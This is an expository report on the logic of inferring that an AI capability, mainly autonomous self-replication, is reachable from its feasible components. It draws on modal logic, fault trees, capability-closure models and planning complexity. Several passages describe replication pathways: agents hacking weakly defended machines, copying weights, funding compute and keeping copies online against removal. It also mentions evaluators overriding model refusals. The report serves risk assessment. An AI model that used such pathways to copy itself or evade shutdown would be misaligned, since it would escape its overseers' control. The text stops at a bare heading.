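# Inferring that a dangerous AI capability is reachable from the feasibility of its components

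## The inference from feasible parts to a feasible whole

People who assess the dangers of artificial intelligence often have to judge an ability that nobody has yet seen in full. A common method is to break it into smaller abilities and judge each of those. The assessor concludes that the whole ability is feasible if every part looks feasible, and that it is out of reach if any part looks out of reach. The first conclusion does not follow as it stands, but the second does if the task requires the missing part.

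In this section, a capability is something that a given AI system, with stated tools, help and resources, can bring about when it or its user tries. A component is a smaller ability or condition that the capability is said to depend on. Someone who makes a possibility argument infers that a capability is within reach because its components are feasible, while someone who makes an inability argument infers that a system lacks a capability because it lacks something the capability requires.

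### Autonomous replication in four parts

Autonomous replication is the ability of an AI system to set up working copies of itself on new computers and keep them going without human help. The best-known breakdown of this ability into components comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) counted a system as capable to the extent that it can make money, buy computing power, install its own weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and supporting software on new machines, and notice when a strategy fails and adopt another. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose their power to restrain advanced AI, still uses a similar list. It adds that some systems with this ability might spread widely while remaining far from able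 to cause large-scale harm.

A simplified version has four components: obtaining money, renting computers, installing a working copy, and keeping the copy running. The last includes the METR team's change of strategy and anything else that might shut the copy down, such as an unpaid bill or a host closing the account.

The possibility argument is that an AI system could replicate by itself because AI agents have earned money, software can rent computers, models can install models, and automatic maintenance is routine. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about a related case, a system that pays for its own operation and extends it with no human involved. They note that digital wallets, cloud computing, agents that earn revenue and automated updating all exist, and hold that "composing existing capabilities" makes such an agent an emerging possibility.

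The inability argument infers that a model lacks a capability because it lacks a component the capability requires. For example, if a model cannot obtain money and replication takes money, then the model cannot replicate. Kinniment and colleagues made a more careful argument of this kind in 2023. They built four agents on GPT-4 and Claude models and tested them on twelve tasks, from finding a password in a file system to carrying out a phishing attack. They were fairly confident that a system able to replicate in the wild could complete most or all of the tasks. Their agents completed only the easiest, so they judged those agents far from capable of replicating. They limited this conclusion to the four agents because further training or better tooling could produce stronger agents from the same models.

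The cruder version falsely assumes that obtaining money is a necessary component, meaning one without which no route to the capability works. In May 2026 Palisade Research, a group that studies AI security risks, published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Its agents broke into test computers, copied model weights across and started working replicas, which went on to do the same to further machines. The agents didn't need to earn money because they took computers over instead of renting them. Obtaining money therefore belongs to one pathway, meaning one set of components that would together be enough, and there is at least one other pathway that doesn't require it.

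### A countermodel with two worlds

The possibility argument has a different fault, which would remain even if every premise were true. Logicians show this kind of fault using possible worlds, where a world is a complete way things could be. On the simple analysis in the online textbook *Logic 2*, a proposition is possible if it is true at some world and necessary if it is true at all of them. A single countermodel is enough to prove an inference invalid. A countermodel is an arrangement of worlds in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

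Let A be "the copy earns its upkeep" and B be "nobody shuts the copy down", and suppose there are only two possible worlds. In the first, the copy advertises for customers and finds them, but this also alerts its host, which removes it, so A is true and B is false. In the second, the copy lies low and earns nothing, so B is true and A is false. A and B are each possible because each is true in one world, but "A and B" is impossible because no world makes both true. In symbols, with ◇ for "possibly", ◇A and ◇B do not entail ◇(A ∧ B).

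Ludwig's *Modal Logic*, a set of worked exercises for students, gives the same countermodel but adds a third world, from which the other two are possible. Ludwig remarks that the inference fails because a different world makes each premise true. The modal gap is the difference between "each part is possible" and "all the parts together are possible". The second claim is about joint possibility, which means that several things can hold at once, in one system and one situation. Philosophers have proposed rules, called recombination principles, for when one may infer the second claim from the first.

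The countermodel does not show that earning money and staying online actually conflict. Either view, that they conflict or that they are compatible, needs its own argument.

Several similar inferences are valid, and Ludwig proves two of them. If A and B are each necessary, then "A and B" is necessary. If A is possible or B is possible, then "A or B" is possible, which is why one workable pathway is enough for a capability, however many others fail. It also follows from the definitions that if A is possible and B holds in every world under consideration, then "A and B" is possible, because B is true wherever A is. For example, if computers are for rent no matter what the agent does, then adding the rental to an otherwise feasible plan keeps the plan feasible. But if hosts turn away customers who behave as such agents must, the feasibility of each part no longer shows that the whole plan is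 feasible.

For example, a person with $1,000 can afford a $700 laptop or a $600 bicycle, but not both, because together they cost $1,300. The only conflict between the two purchases is that they draw on the same money.

Autonomous replication has a budget of this kind too. For an agent to fund itself, Qu and colleagues require that its expected revenue over some period at least equal its operating cost:

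E[R] ≥ C_inference + C_tools + C_cloud + C_transactions + C_retries

The last term covers failed attempts. They cite an agent that earned about $200 in a week from some 2,000 blog posts, and a different system with a reported operating cost of roughly a dollar an hour. At that rate, running the agent for a week would cost about $168, leaving $32 for any expenses the hourly figure excludes. But this calculation shows little until both figures come from the same system. Their condition for persistence is also a comparison, because new copies must come online faster than anyone takes old ones down. Neither condition concerns a single component, so an assessor could tick all four items on the list without checking either condition.

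The possibility argument leaves out what the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz called compossibility. Things are compossible if they can belong to the same world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Modal Metaphysics* illustrates the idea with two men, Don and Ron, each of whom is the tallest man at the same time. Either could exist, but no world contains both. Two men who were merely over two metres tall could exist together. Leibniz thought that not all possible things could exist, since "they get in one another's way". *Leibniz on Compossibility*, by Messina and Rutherford, reports that scholars dispute exactly how he understood the relation. The tallest-man example probably does not fit his mature view of what individuals are like.

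The example is still useful as an extreme case, because Don and Ron exclude each other by contradiction and not through any shortage. The components of an AI capability seldom contradict each other. They are more like the laptop and the bicycle, in that more money, more time or a better-placed actor may remove the conflict between them.

### Which inferences are valid

Four inferences between parts and wholes turn up in arguments about capabilities. Two of them are safe.

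| Inference | Verdict | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Each component is possible, so the whole is possible | Invalid | A copy could earn its upkeep and a copy could escape shutdown, but perhaps never the same copy |
| The whole is possible, so each necessary component is possible | Valid | If replication can happen, a working copy can get onto a new machine |
| A necessary component is impossible, so the whole is impossible | Valid | If no machine within reach can run the model, replication cannot happen |
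| The whole is impossible, so some component is impossible | Invalid | Replication might fail only because upkeep costs more than the copy earns |

The third row is the contrapositive of the second, and the fourth is the contrapositive of the first, so anyone who accepts one of a pair has to accept the other. Both valid rows hold only for components that are necessary to the whole. Palisade's agents didn't need to earn money to replicate, so their replication doesn't show whether they could have earned enough to keep running. Some safety cases use the inference in the third row, when a developer argues that a model is safe because it lacks something a disaster would require.

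The fourth row matters most when something has gone wrong. Tests that the AI company Anthropic announced in October 2026, described in The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, suggest that a system can fail at a whole task without failing at any part of it. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could carry out the many steps needed for replication but struggled to complete the sequence from start to finish. An engineer looking for the one step that these models could not do might find none. Their difficulty doesn't mean the task is impossible, and stronger models did complete the sequence in simplified tests.

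### Five senses of "possible"

The verdicts in the table hold only while "possible" keeps one meaning throughout, and it has several. One cannot go from Auckland to Sydney by train, to borrow an example from *Logic 2*. There is no contradiction in the idea of such a journey, and no law of physics against it. There is just no railway. Arguments about AI capabilities move among at least five senses:

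- Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. Nearly every capability that people argue about passes this test.
- It is physically possible if the laws of nature allow it.
- It is technically feasible if somebody could do it with methods and equipment that exist.
- It is reachable if a named actor could attain it from a stated starting point, within a stated time and budget.
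- It is possible for all we know if our evidence does not rule it out.

With the deadline set at the present, the first four senses are nested. Whatever a particular group can reach today is technically feasible, whatever is technically feasible is physically possible, and whatever is physically possible is logically possible. A capability that is possible in a narrower sense is therefore possible in every wider one. Inferring the narrower sense from the wider is a mistake, but a tempting one, because evidence for the wider senses is much easier to get. Impossibility works in the opposite direction. No group can reach a capability that physics forbids, but a capability that one group cannot reach may be easy for another.

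"Possible for all we know" differs from the other senses of "possible" because it describes someone's evidence. When people say that it might be raining, *Logic 2* notes, they mean only that their evidence is compatible with rain. To someone who has not done the division, 1,001 might be a prime number, but it is 7 × 11 × 13 and could not be prime under any circumstances. Something can therefore be possible for all we know and impossible in every other sense. A safety assessor who reports that a model "could possibly" replicate may be reporting either a finding about the model or a gap in the testing.

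### Feasible for whom, by when, and with what

Political philosophers disagree about what makes a proposal feasible, and the same difficulties arise in judging whether an AI capability is feasible. In *The feasibility issue*, Southwood sorts the main accounts into three families. According to the first, something is feasible if someone can achieve it without undue cost. Southwood objects that whether something is ruinously expensive seems to be a different question from whether it is infeasible.

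The second family appeals to probability. An outcome can be feasible even when it is very improbable. Southwood is almost certain not to do a chicken dance in front of his boss, although he could. In 2007, he and Geoffrey Brennan proposed a better version, in which an outcome is feasible for an agent if the agent would be reasonably likely to succeed if it tried. The definition of a capability given earlier takes the same form. In the standard counterexample, the swimmer Michael Phelps has a phobia of jellyfish so severe that he cannot even try to rescue someone from water that contains them. He would succeed if he tried, but many people hesitate to call the rescue feasible.

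The same puzzle arises with AI models that have been trained to refuse. Kinniment and colleagues wanted to measure ability rather than inclination, so they replaced each refusal with a sentence expressing willingness and let the model continue. That is the right choice if the worry is a thief who has the weights and can train the refusals away. The results are less informative about a customer who can reach the model only through the company's own service and cannot train the refusals away.

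Accounts in the third family treat feasibility as a restricted kind of possibility. David Wiens, whose version Southwood considers the most developed, counts something as feasible if it is possible given our current stock of all-purpose resources, which include technology, institutions and motivation as well as money. This restriction excludes a lot but is still too weak. A given person could win ten lotteries in a day with the resources we have now, but no one would call that feasible. Similarly, a single lucky success by an AI agent proves that a result is possible, but not that anyone could rely on getting it.

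None of the three has won general agreement, but they all suggest that a claim that a capability is feasible is incomplete unless it specifies the actor, the resources and the time available, because feasibility can depend on each. Southwood observes, for example, that closing a country's offshore asylum centres this year may be more feasible than closing them this week. He also points out that even if every member of a group can do their part, the members may not be able to work together as the task requires.

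The claim that "AI can replicate itself" is also incomplete without its conditions. Palisade's agents succeeded in up to 81 percent of attempts, against 6 percent for the best models a year earlier. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the target machines had weak defences and that the researchers told the agents which ones to attack. Models whose weights stay on their developers' servers could not copy themselves, and installed a freely available model instead. Replication has already happened for agents with access to weights and a list of poorly defended targets, so no argument is needed to show that it is possible. It is a different claim that an agent can replicate when it must first find suitable machines and faces ordinary defences.

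The list of required components can even depend on who the actor is. Kinniment and colleagues left out the ability to escape from a developer's control because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful after someone had leaked or stolen the weights. A thief already has the weights, but a model inside the company's data centre would first have to get them out, which may be the hardest step.

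### An argument that changes its meaning halfway

Here is an argument with nothing obviously wrong in it:

1. It is possible for an AI agent to earn money online.
2. It is possible for an AI agent to install a working copy of a model on another computer.
3. It is possible that such a copy would run for months before anybody removed it.
4. So it is possible for an AI system to replicate autonomously this year.

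The first premise is true in that some agent has done what it describes. The second is true of particular agents in a test with weak defences. Unless somebody has measured how long copies survive, the third means only that no one knows it to be false. Yet the conclusion sounds like a claim about what a system can reach by December. Even setting the modal gap aside, the premises don't support that claim, because the third reflects only a lack of knowledge.

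The inference still fails if we weaken its conclusion to "for all we know, an AI system could replicate this year." Several claims can each be true for all we know, even when we know they are not all true together. If a coin lies under one of two cups, then for all we know it is under the left one, and for all we know it is under the right one, but we know it is not under both. A better third premise would help, with figures for how long copies last, on whose machines, and against what efforts to remove them.

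A paper by Qu and colleagues contains a milder shift of this kind. Its central claim is that self-sustaining agents are a "near-term possibility", but its replies to objections defend only the weaker claim that such agents could exist. Qu and colleagues reply that economic difficulty may delay these agents but does not preclude them, and that control by cloud providers and governments affects "prevalence, not existence". These are fair answers to someone who thinks such agents could never exist, but they don't support "near-term". That part of the claim has to rest on the inventory of existing technologies, and Qu and colleagues concede that there is still limited evidence of agents supporting themselves over long periods in realistic conditions.

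## Listing the components and checking that they can be held together

Palisade's agents replicated without earning any money, although making money is the first item on METR's list of requirements for replication. We can therefore reason from a list of components only if it distinguishes those that a task requires together from those that are alternatives to each other.

### AND gates, OR gates and pathways

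Engineers have a standard way to draw this structure. A fault tree puts a failure at the top, such as the loss of an aircraft's brakes, and the possible causes below it. Security analysts draw attack trees, with an attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it below. In both kinds of tree, gates join the lower items to the higher ones. An AND gate needs all of its inputs and an OR gate needs only one. A small tree for autonomous replication might look like this:

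- Replicate (AND)
  - Get a set of model weights (OR)
    - Copy its own weights
    - Download a freely available model
  - Get a machine (OR)
    - Earn money and rent one
    - Break into one
  - Install the model
  - Keep the copy running

A pathway includes everything at each AND gate and one option at each OR gate. With two ways to get weights and two ways to get a machine, this tree has 2 × 2 = 4 pathways. A third way to get a machine would make six. Because the numbers multiply, a tree with ten two-option choices has over a thousand pathways, and a list written by hand may well omit some.

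Marking each of the bottom items as feasible or infeasible and carrying the marks upward works only in some cases. Under an OR gate, one feasible item makes the whole feasible. For example, an agent that can break into a machine can get a machine. The whole is infeasible only if every alternative is, including those that nobody thought to draw. Under an AND gate, one infeasible item makes the whole infeasible, but four feasible items don't show that the whole is feasible, because each may be possible without all four being possible together (the modal gap). Analysts often put probabilities on the items instead of marks, but the same problem remains because they must then determine whether the items are independent.

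### Necessary or merely helpful

A component is necessary if it appears on every pathway. In the tree above, installing the model and keeping it running are on all four pathways, while earning money is on two. Other components help but are on no pathway. Faster machines, for example, would speed up replication, but an agent could manage without them, so their absence doesn't support an inability argument.

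Whether a component is necessary depends on how broadly it is described. A model may have to get a machine without having to rent one. Inability arguments often fail because the component is necessary only when described broadly, while the evidence covers only a narrow version of it. For example, a model's failure to open an account with a cloud provider is evidence about its ability to rent a machine, but it is little evidence about its ability to get one in other ways.

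One can sometimes test directly whether a component is necessary by removing it and seeing whether the outcome still occurs. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) includes such a test in its study of agent skills, which are add-ons that give an AI agent new abilities. Security tools usually scan skills one at a time, and the researchers wanted to know when skills that pass these scans become risky in combination. They gave nine models the same combination of skills and the same request. Some models downloaded a file and ran it, while others refused almost every time. But compliance was highest, at 17 of 18 cases, in a control condition with no skills installed. The suspicious pair of skills was therefore not necessary for compliance, and the researchers concluded that the model's own disposition determined whether the risk became real.

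### How finely to divide

If the division is too coarse, a component may simply restate the disputed capability. For example, "survive every attempt at removal" is hardly easier to assess than replication itself. A coarse label can also cover different tasks on different pathways. Keeping a copy running on a rented machine means paying the bill and following the host's rules, while on a machine the agent has broken into, it means escaping the owner's notice. Evidence that an agent can do one is poor evidence that it can do the other, so the tree should list them separately.

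Dividing a capability too finely causes the opposite problem. As the components get smaller, it gets easier to show that a model can do each one, but more of the difficulty lies in combining them. For example, every computer program is a string of characters, and any language model can produce any character, but this doesn't show which programs a model can write.

It is sensible to stop dividing a component once someone has evidence about it under the conditions that the task would impose. The entry should also include amounts. Anyone who has heard of an agent earning something could tick off "obtain money", whereas a tester could check "earn $170 a week for ten weeks, without breaking the host's rules". Conflicts between components are also often invisible without amounts, because two entries that each require "some money" look compatible however small the budget is.

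### The component that coordinates the rest

The list also needs an entry for coordinating the other components, which means choosing the order of the steps, passing the result of one step to the next, noticing when a step has failed, and trying something else. METR's list covers part of this with its entry on changing a failing strategy. The small models in Anthropic's tests seem to have struggled with this coordination.

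Coordination is easy to leave off the list of components because it isn't a step. Whoever writes the plan has already done some of it by ordering the steps, and testers also do some when they give a model one step at a time with the right files already in place.

The fifth component, "coordinate the other four," is the claim that one system can carry out the other four as parts of a single task, so the agent doesn't need a sixth to coordinate all five. For the same reason, nobody can test coordination without other components to coordinate. The work of coordination also grows faster than the list. Four components have 6 pairs that might need fitting together, and ten have 45.

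### Capabilities as nodes and rules

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) formally models how capabilities combine, using a directed hypergraph, in which one link can join more than two nodes. Each node is a capability, and each link is a rule with a set of inputs and a set of outputs. When all of a rule's inputs are present, all of its outputs become present too. An AND gate is a single rule with several inputs, and an OR gate is several rules with the same output.

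The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is everything the set leads to. To compute it, one starts with the nodes in A, applies every rule whose inputs are all present, adds the outputs, and repeats until a round adds nothing new. Every round before the last adds at least one node, so the process must end. It is also quick, because the work grows roughly in proportion to the size of the rulebook.

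Spera illustrates this with an AI system that books a trip to Paris. The system starts with two capabilities, understanding the request and looking up the customer's profile.

| Round | Inputs present | New capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Understanding the request | Flight search, hotel search, visa check |
| 2 | Customer profile, flight search and hotel search | Finding the best price |
| 3 | Best price and visa check; best price alone | Booking a flight; booking a hotel |
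| 4 | Both bookings; the flight booking; the hotel booking | Itinerary; travel insurance; local activities |
| 5 | Flight booking, hotel booking and insurance | A discounted package |

The system ends with all twelve capabilities in the example. A sixth round would add nothing.

For safety purposes, Spera marks some nodes as forbidden and counts a starting set as safe if its closure contains none of them. The paper's main result is that two safe sets can become unsafe when joined, and three nodes are enough to prove it. Let W be "has model weights", M be "has a machine" and R be "replicates", with R forbidden. The only rule is {W, M} → R. Then:

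- cl({W}) = {W}, which is safe.
- cl({M}) = {M}, which is safe.
- cl({W, M}) = {W, M, R}, which is unsafe.

In this model, an agent with weights but no machine is harmless, and so is one with a machine but no weights. The two can replicate if they share what they have. Spera concludes that checking components one at a time can't guarantee the safety of a system that combines them. An assessor who misses a danger that the parts create together makes the opposite error to the modal gap.

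The more inputs a rule has, the more ways there are to split a dangerous combination into two harmless parts. A rule with k inputs has 2^(k−1) − 1 such splits, provided that no other rule leads to the same result. In a later paper, *Safety as Computation*, Spera (2026) extracts a five-input rule from hotel-booking dialogues. Its inputs, which include the number of people and the length of stay, can be split in 15 ways.

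Checking every pair of components isn't enough either. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) reports failures in the software that surrounds an AI model where three components together produced unsafe behaviour, although each component and each pair was safe.

### Checking Spera's other results

Spera also tried to measure how common joint requirements are, using 900 trajectories (records of the steps in a multi-tool task) from two public benchmarks. In 383 trajectories (42.6 percent), at least one step needed several earlier results at once. The rate was 47.4 percent in ToolBench and 36.5 percent in TaskBench.

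An automated rule did most of the identifying. Annotators checked a tenth of the sample and agreed well with each other, with a kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But Spera concedes that the rule might count too many or too few, and that one team processed both benchmarks in the same way. Two more benchmarks were meant as an independent check, but the paper lists their results as pending. The figure also covers only ordinary tool use, so it is evidence that AND structure is common, but not that safe parts often combine into something dangerous.

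Spera has a commercial interest in the method. NVIDIA's *Startup Uses Speech AI to Coach Contact-Center Agents Into Boosting Customer Satisfaction* identifies Spera as founder and chief executive of Minerva CQ, which makes AI software for contact centres. A footnote in Spera's paper discloses a provisional patent on its methods.

One of the paper's theorems is false, and its own three-node example is enough to refute it. Theorem 8.4 states that the gain from adding capabilities is submodular, which means that it shows diminishing returns: a node never adds more to a larger set than it would have added to a smaller one. Spera measures the gain as the number of extra nodes in the closure. Starting from nothing, with g for the gain:

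g({W}) = 1, g({M}) = 1, g({W, M}) = 3

Adding M to the empty set gains 1. Adding M after W gains 2, because it also adds R. The returns increase, so the gain is not submodular. Spera's proof relies on the claim that closure size shows diminishing returns in every finite closure system, and this example is a counterexample.

The error matters in practice because Spera uses the theorem to support a shortcut, which is to add capabilities one at a time, always choosing the one that unlocks the most. Spera claims that this guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible gain. Suppose two capabilities can be added. W and M each unlock nothing alone but together unlock 100 further nodes, while X and Y each unlock one node alone. The shortcut leads to X and Y, for a total gain of 4 nodes, counting X and Y themselves, whereas W and M would have gained 102. An assessor who ranks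 missing components by what each would add alone can likewise overlook a component that matters only because of what the system already has.

Spera also overstates how hard it is to recognise a pathway. The paper defines a minimal unsafe set as one that leads to a forbidden node but would not if any one member were removed. In this report's terms, that is a pathway with no unnecessary components. Spera claims that checking whether a set is minimal unsafe is coNP-complete, which would mean that no quick method exists unless P = NP. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP. However, one can check a set of ten components with eleven quick calculations, by computing the closure of the whole set and then of the ten sets that each leave out one member. Finding all the pathways can take much longer, because there may be an enormous number of them.

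Neither mistake affects the three-node result or the method for computing a closure.

### What the closure takes for granted

A closure calculation can't test the rules that go into it. In another paper, Spera (2026), in *Capability Safety as Datalog*, proves that computing a closure is equivalent to drawing every conclusion from a set of statements of the form "if p and q, then r". Spera acknowledges that the basic connection is an old one. It has a consequence for possibility arguments. Suppose an assessor writes the rule

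{weights, machine, installation, upkeep} → replication

and then finds evidence for each of the four inputs. The closure will contain replication, and the output will look like a proof that the parts add up to the whole. But the assessor put that step in by hand. A critic who doubts that the four can occur together will either reject the rule or deny that one system can ever have all four inputs at once, and the calculation doesn't answer either objection.

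Rules can be based on data. Spera's *Safety as Computation* extracts rules from customer dialogues and keeps only those whose outcome followed at least 75 percent of the time when the inputs were present. This is better than writing rules by intuition, but the closure then treats a rule that held 76 percent of the time as if it always held. For a capability that nobody has yet seen, a rule for the final step can't be extracted this way because there are no records of that step.

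The model's other large assumption, which Spera calls the Monotonicity Assumption, is that once a system gains a capability, it keeps it for as long as the plan lasts. This is reasonable for many software functions, since searching for flights doesn't destroy the ability to search again. It is much less reasonable for money, time or an unblemished account, which can be used up or lost. Even in the Paris example, the system books a flight, a hotel and insurance, and no rule checks whether the customer can pay for all of them.

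Researchers in AI planning, the study of how to find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, call a problem delete-free if its actions require only that certain things be present and only ever add things. In such a problem, goals that can each be reached from the same starting point can also be reached together. If one plan reaches A and another reaches B, carrying out the first and then the second achieves both, because the first removes nothing the second needs and the second doesn't remove A.

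This is consistent with the three-node case, where two safe sets had an unsafe union. Joint reachability is about several things that one starting set can reach, but the three-node case compares different starting sets, and R can't be reached from either {W} or {M}.

Anyone who uses a closure in a possibility argument is therefore assuming that there is no modal gap. That assumption may be correct in a particular case, but it needs a defense.

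### When actions use things up

The standard results on what happens without that assumption come from Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*. STRIPS is an early planning language in which each action has preconditions, a list of conditions that it makes true, and a list of conditions that it makes false. If S is the set of conditions that hold now and the action's preconditions are met, the new state is

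S′ = (S ∪ added conditions) \ deleted conditions

where the last part means "with the deleted conditions taken out". Bylander asked how hard it is to decide whether any sequence of actions reaches the goal. The answer depends on what the actions may do.

| What actions may do | Difficulty of deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|
| Require that things be present, and add things | Polynomial |
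| Require that things be present or absent, and add things | NP-complete |
| Require that things be present or absent, and add or delete things | PSPACE-complete |

A polynomial problem is one that a computer can solve in a time that grows as some fixed power of the problem's size. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but nobody knows a quick way to find one. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but perhaps an unreasonable amount of time. Most researchers believe they are harder than NP-complete problems, but Bylander's paper assumes this rather than proving it.

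The length of the plans explains much of the difference. If actions only add conditions, every useful action makes at least one new condition true, so a problem with 20 conditions never needs more than 20 steps. When actions can also delete conditions, a plan may have to make the same condition true and false many times. The shortest plan might then visit a large share of the 2^20 (about a million) possible states.

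In the middle row of the table, nothing is deleted, but two goals can still exclude each other when an action requires that something be absent. For example, if a copy can stay online only while its host has not been alerted, then it can't stay online after alerting the host by advertising, even though it has used nothing up.

These are worst-case results, and they don't mean that every realistic problem is hard. Bylander found that some restricted problems with deletions can still be solved in polynomial time, for example when each action changes only one condition and requires only that things be present. A hard planning problem also doesn't make a capability safe, because an attacker needs to find only one plan that works. But unless these classes of problem turn out to be easy, no quick general method, including assessing the components one by one, can give the right answer for every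 plan whose steps interfere with each other.

The same difficulty arises in security analysis. *Safety Graph* (2026) combines attack steps, equipment faults and safety barriers in a single model of computer-controlled physical systems, and translates the model into a planning problem. Deciding whether an attack can cascade through the system to a given target is again PSPACE-complete. An analyst can't evaluate such a model simply by working up from the bottom, even though it may resemble an attack tree.

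Some goals can be achieved together only by taking steps in the right order, not by finishing one goal and then starting on the other. Bylander gives the example of the Sussman anomaly, a well-known puzzle in which block C starts on top of block A, with block B beside them on the table. The two goals are to get A onto B and B onto C, and only one block can be moved at a time. Someone who puts A on B first must take it off again to move B, while putting B on C first buries A under both. The solution is to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B.

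### A budget of 100 units

Suppose an agent has 100 units of money. Renting enough machines to run a copy costs 60, and reserving spare machines in case the host closes the account costs 70. The agent must do both to survive for a year.

In a delete-free model, the rules would be:

- {money} → {machines}
- {money} → {spares}
- {machines, spares} → {survival}

Starting from money, the first round adds machines and spares, and the second adds survival. The model's verdict is that survival is reachable.

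Now suppose each purchase reduces the balance. If the agent rents the machines first, it has 40 units left but needs 70 for the spares. If it reserves the spares first, it has 30 left but needs 60 for the machines. Either way it is 30 units short, for the same reason that the laptop and the bicycle could not both be bought.

The shortage isn't the end of the matter, since there are several ways to cover it. Let s be the spending that serves both purposes and e be any extra income. The agent can afford the plan if

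60 + 70 − s ≤ 100 + e

or in other words if s + e is at least 30. Perhaps some of the spare machines can do ordinary work until the agent needs them, which would save 30 units. Perhaps the agent can earn 30 units before the second bill arrives. Each of these is a further claim that needs its own evidence, and each may bring a conflict of its own. An agent that takes on customers to earn the 30 units may attract the attention that it wanted the spares to guard against.

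### One agent or several

A second agent with its own 100 units would also solve the problem, since one could pay for the machines and the other for the spares. The logician Marc Pauly's work makes it possible to state exactly why this helps. Pauly (1999), in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*, introduced formulas of the form ⟨C⟩φ, which mean that the group C can guarantee φ whatever everybody else does. One of the axioms of Pauly's coalition logic is

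(⟨C⟩φ ∧ ⟨D⟩ψ) → ⟨C ∪ D⟩(φ ∧ ψ), provided that C and D have no members in common.

If one group can guarantee φ and a separate group can guarantee ψ, then the two groups together can guarantee both, because each can do its part. This inference from separate abilities to a joint ability is valid.

The condition about members is essential because one agent may be able to do either of two things but not both. A person with one coin can place it heads up or tails up, but not both at once. Likewise, the agent with 100 units can buy the machines or the spares, but not both. The axiom doesn't apply to these cases because C and D are the same agent. Philosophers' rules for combining possibilities include conditions with a similar purpose.

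"Guarantee" is also a demanding word. An agent that can keep a copy online only if nobody looks for it can't guarantee that the copy stays online, so the axiom doesn't apply to that ability. Requiring guarantees is what makes the axiom safe. If one group could guarantee φ and a separate group could guarantee that φ is false, then together they could guarantee a contradiction, which is impossible in the logic. Two separate groups therefore never have guarantees that exclude each other. Most claims about AI capabilities are weaker than guarantees, because they mean only that a system could do something if circumstances were favourable.

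Separate agents sometimes share resources. *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) identifies the assumption behind the axiom, that any action open to one group can be combined with any action open to a different group. The paper then develops a logic without it. Two AI agents that spend from the same account of 100 units break the assumption, because once one has spent 60, the other can't spend 70. The same is true of two copies of a model that share a fixed allowance of computing time.

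Agents may also fail because they can't agree on a plan. Suppose two agents must each choose one of two servers and will succeed only if they choose the same one. Two combinations of choices work, so in ordinary coalition logic the pair is able to succeed. But if the agents can't communicate, neither knows which server the other will choose. *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* develops a separate notion of joint ability for agents who can't share their strategies. So for a group of AI agents, the coordinating component includes some way of settling on the same plan.

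### A checklist for conflicts

The following questions apply to one pathway at a time, because a conflict on one pathway may be absent from another.

- Do the components draw on the same resources? Add up the money, computing time, memory and human attention for the whole pathway, and don't stop at pairs. Three components that cost 40 units each fit a budget of 100 two at a time, but not all together.
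- Does the order matter? Look for a step that undoes an earlier one or uses up something that a later one needs. If one order fails, try others before calling the plan impossible, as the puzzle with the three blocks illustrates.
- Does success at one component interfere with another, as advertising may interfere with staying online? The interference can come from other people, who may respond to one step in a way that blocks the next.
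- Do the components have to hold at the same time, and for how long? A machine that is free for two hours is no use for an installation that takes three. Income that arrives in April doesn't pay a bill that is due in March.
- Does one system have all the components, or do several systems have them between them? If one model can earn money and a different model can install copies, the evidence is about the pair. The assessor then has to ask whether the two would ever work together, whether they have separate resources, and what would coordinate them.

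## When philosophers allow possible parts to be combined

A checklist can reveal conflicts between components, but an assessor who finds none may have missed one. Philosophers debate a more general version of this problem, which is when someone who knows that two things are possible separately can justifiably conclude that they are possible together. Much of the recent debate goes back to *Modal Epistemology*, a 1998 paper in which Peter van Inwagen complained that philosophers claim to know far more about what is possible than they do.

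### Purple cows and transparent iron

Many philosophers would say without hesitation that a cow could be naturally purple, but van Inwagen asked what they had done to find out. In a passage that *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* quotes, he points out that chemistry would have to allow a purple pigment, and that the instructions for making it and placing it in the coat would have to fit into DNA that was still cow DNA. Philosophers who call such a cow possible have usually not investigated either requirement.

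His other well-known example is a three-inch sheet of solid iron that lets visible light through. We can easily imagine a scientist accepting a Nobel Prize for making transparent iron and holding up a clear slab to a cheering crowd, but the slab could be glass. As *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* notes, the scene fits equally well with a prank or a plot to fool the public. Van Inwagen concludes, in a passage Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri quote at length in *Moderate Modal Skepticism*, that the imagined world is neither one with transparent iron nor one without it, because the imaginer has left the matter open. To settle it, the imaginer would have to imagine the metal's structure in about as much detail as a physicist trying to explain superconductivity.

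Van Inwagen doubted only possibilities remote from ordinary life. He granted that a table could have stood two feet to the left, that John F. Kennedy could have died of natural causes, and that whatever is actual is possible. He compared judging the remote cases to judging the distance of the sun and moon by eye. People in earlier times judged nearby distances well, which made them confident in their wrong estimates for the sun and moon.

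The dispute is about metaphysical possibility. *The Epistemology of Modality* (Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner, 2007, revised 2021) explains that this is usually taken to be wider than physical possibility and narrower than logical possibility. The laws of nature don't limit metaphysical possibility, but on a common view the natures of things do. For example, water without hydrogen is easy to imagine but impossible, because anything without hydrogen would not be water.

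Van Inwagen thought that many philosophers wrongly treat the absence of a contradiction as proof of possibility. If a map labels some islands "uninhabitable" but isn't meant to label every uninhabitable one, an island without the label may still be uninhabitable. The *Precis* adds an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga. "Some prime number is a prime minister" contains no contradiction in formal logic, but no number could hold office.

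Two possibility claims can also seem equally plausible and still be incompatible. Suppose one person says, "It is possible that I exist and nothing material exists," and another says, "It is possible that I exist and nothing immaterial exists." If a material thing could never become immaterial or have been immaterial from the start, and vice versa, then the first claim implies that the speaker is not material, and the second implies that the speaker is material. If both people are talking about the same person, at least one claim is false, however easy each possibility is to imagine.

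### What Yablo's test requires

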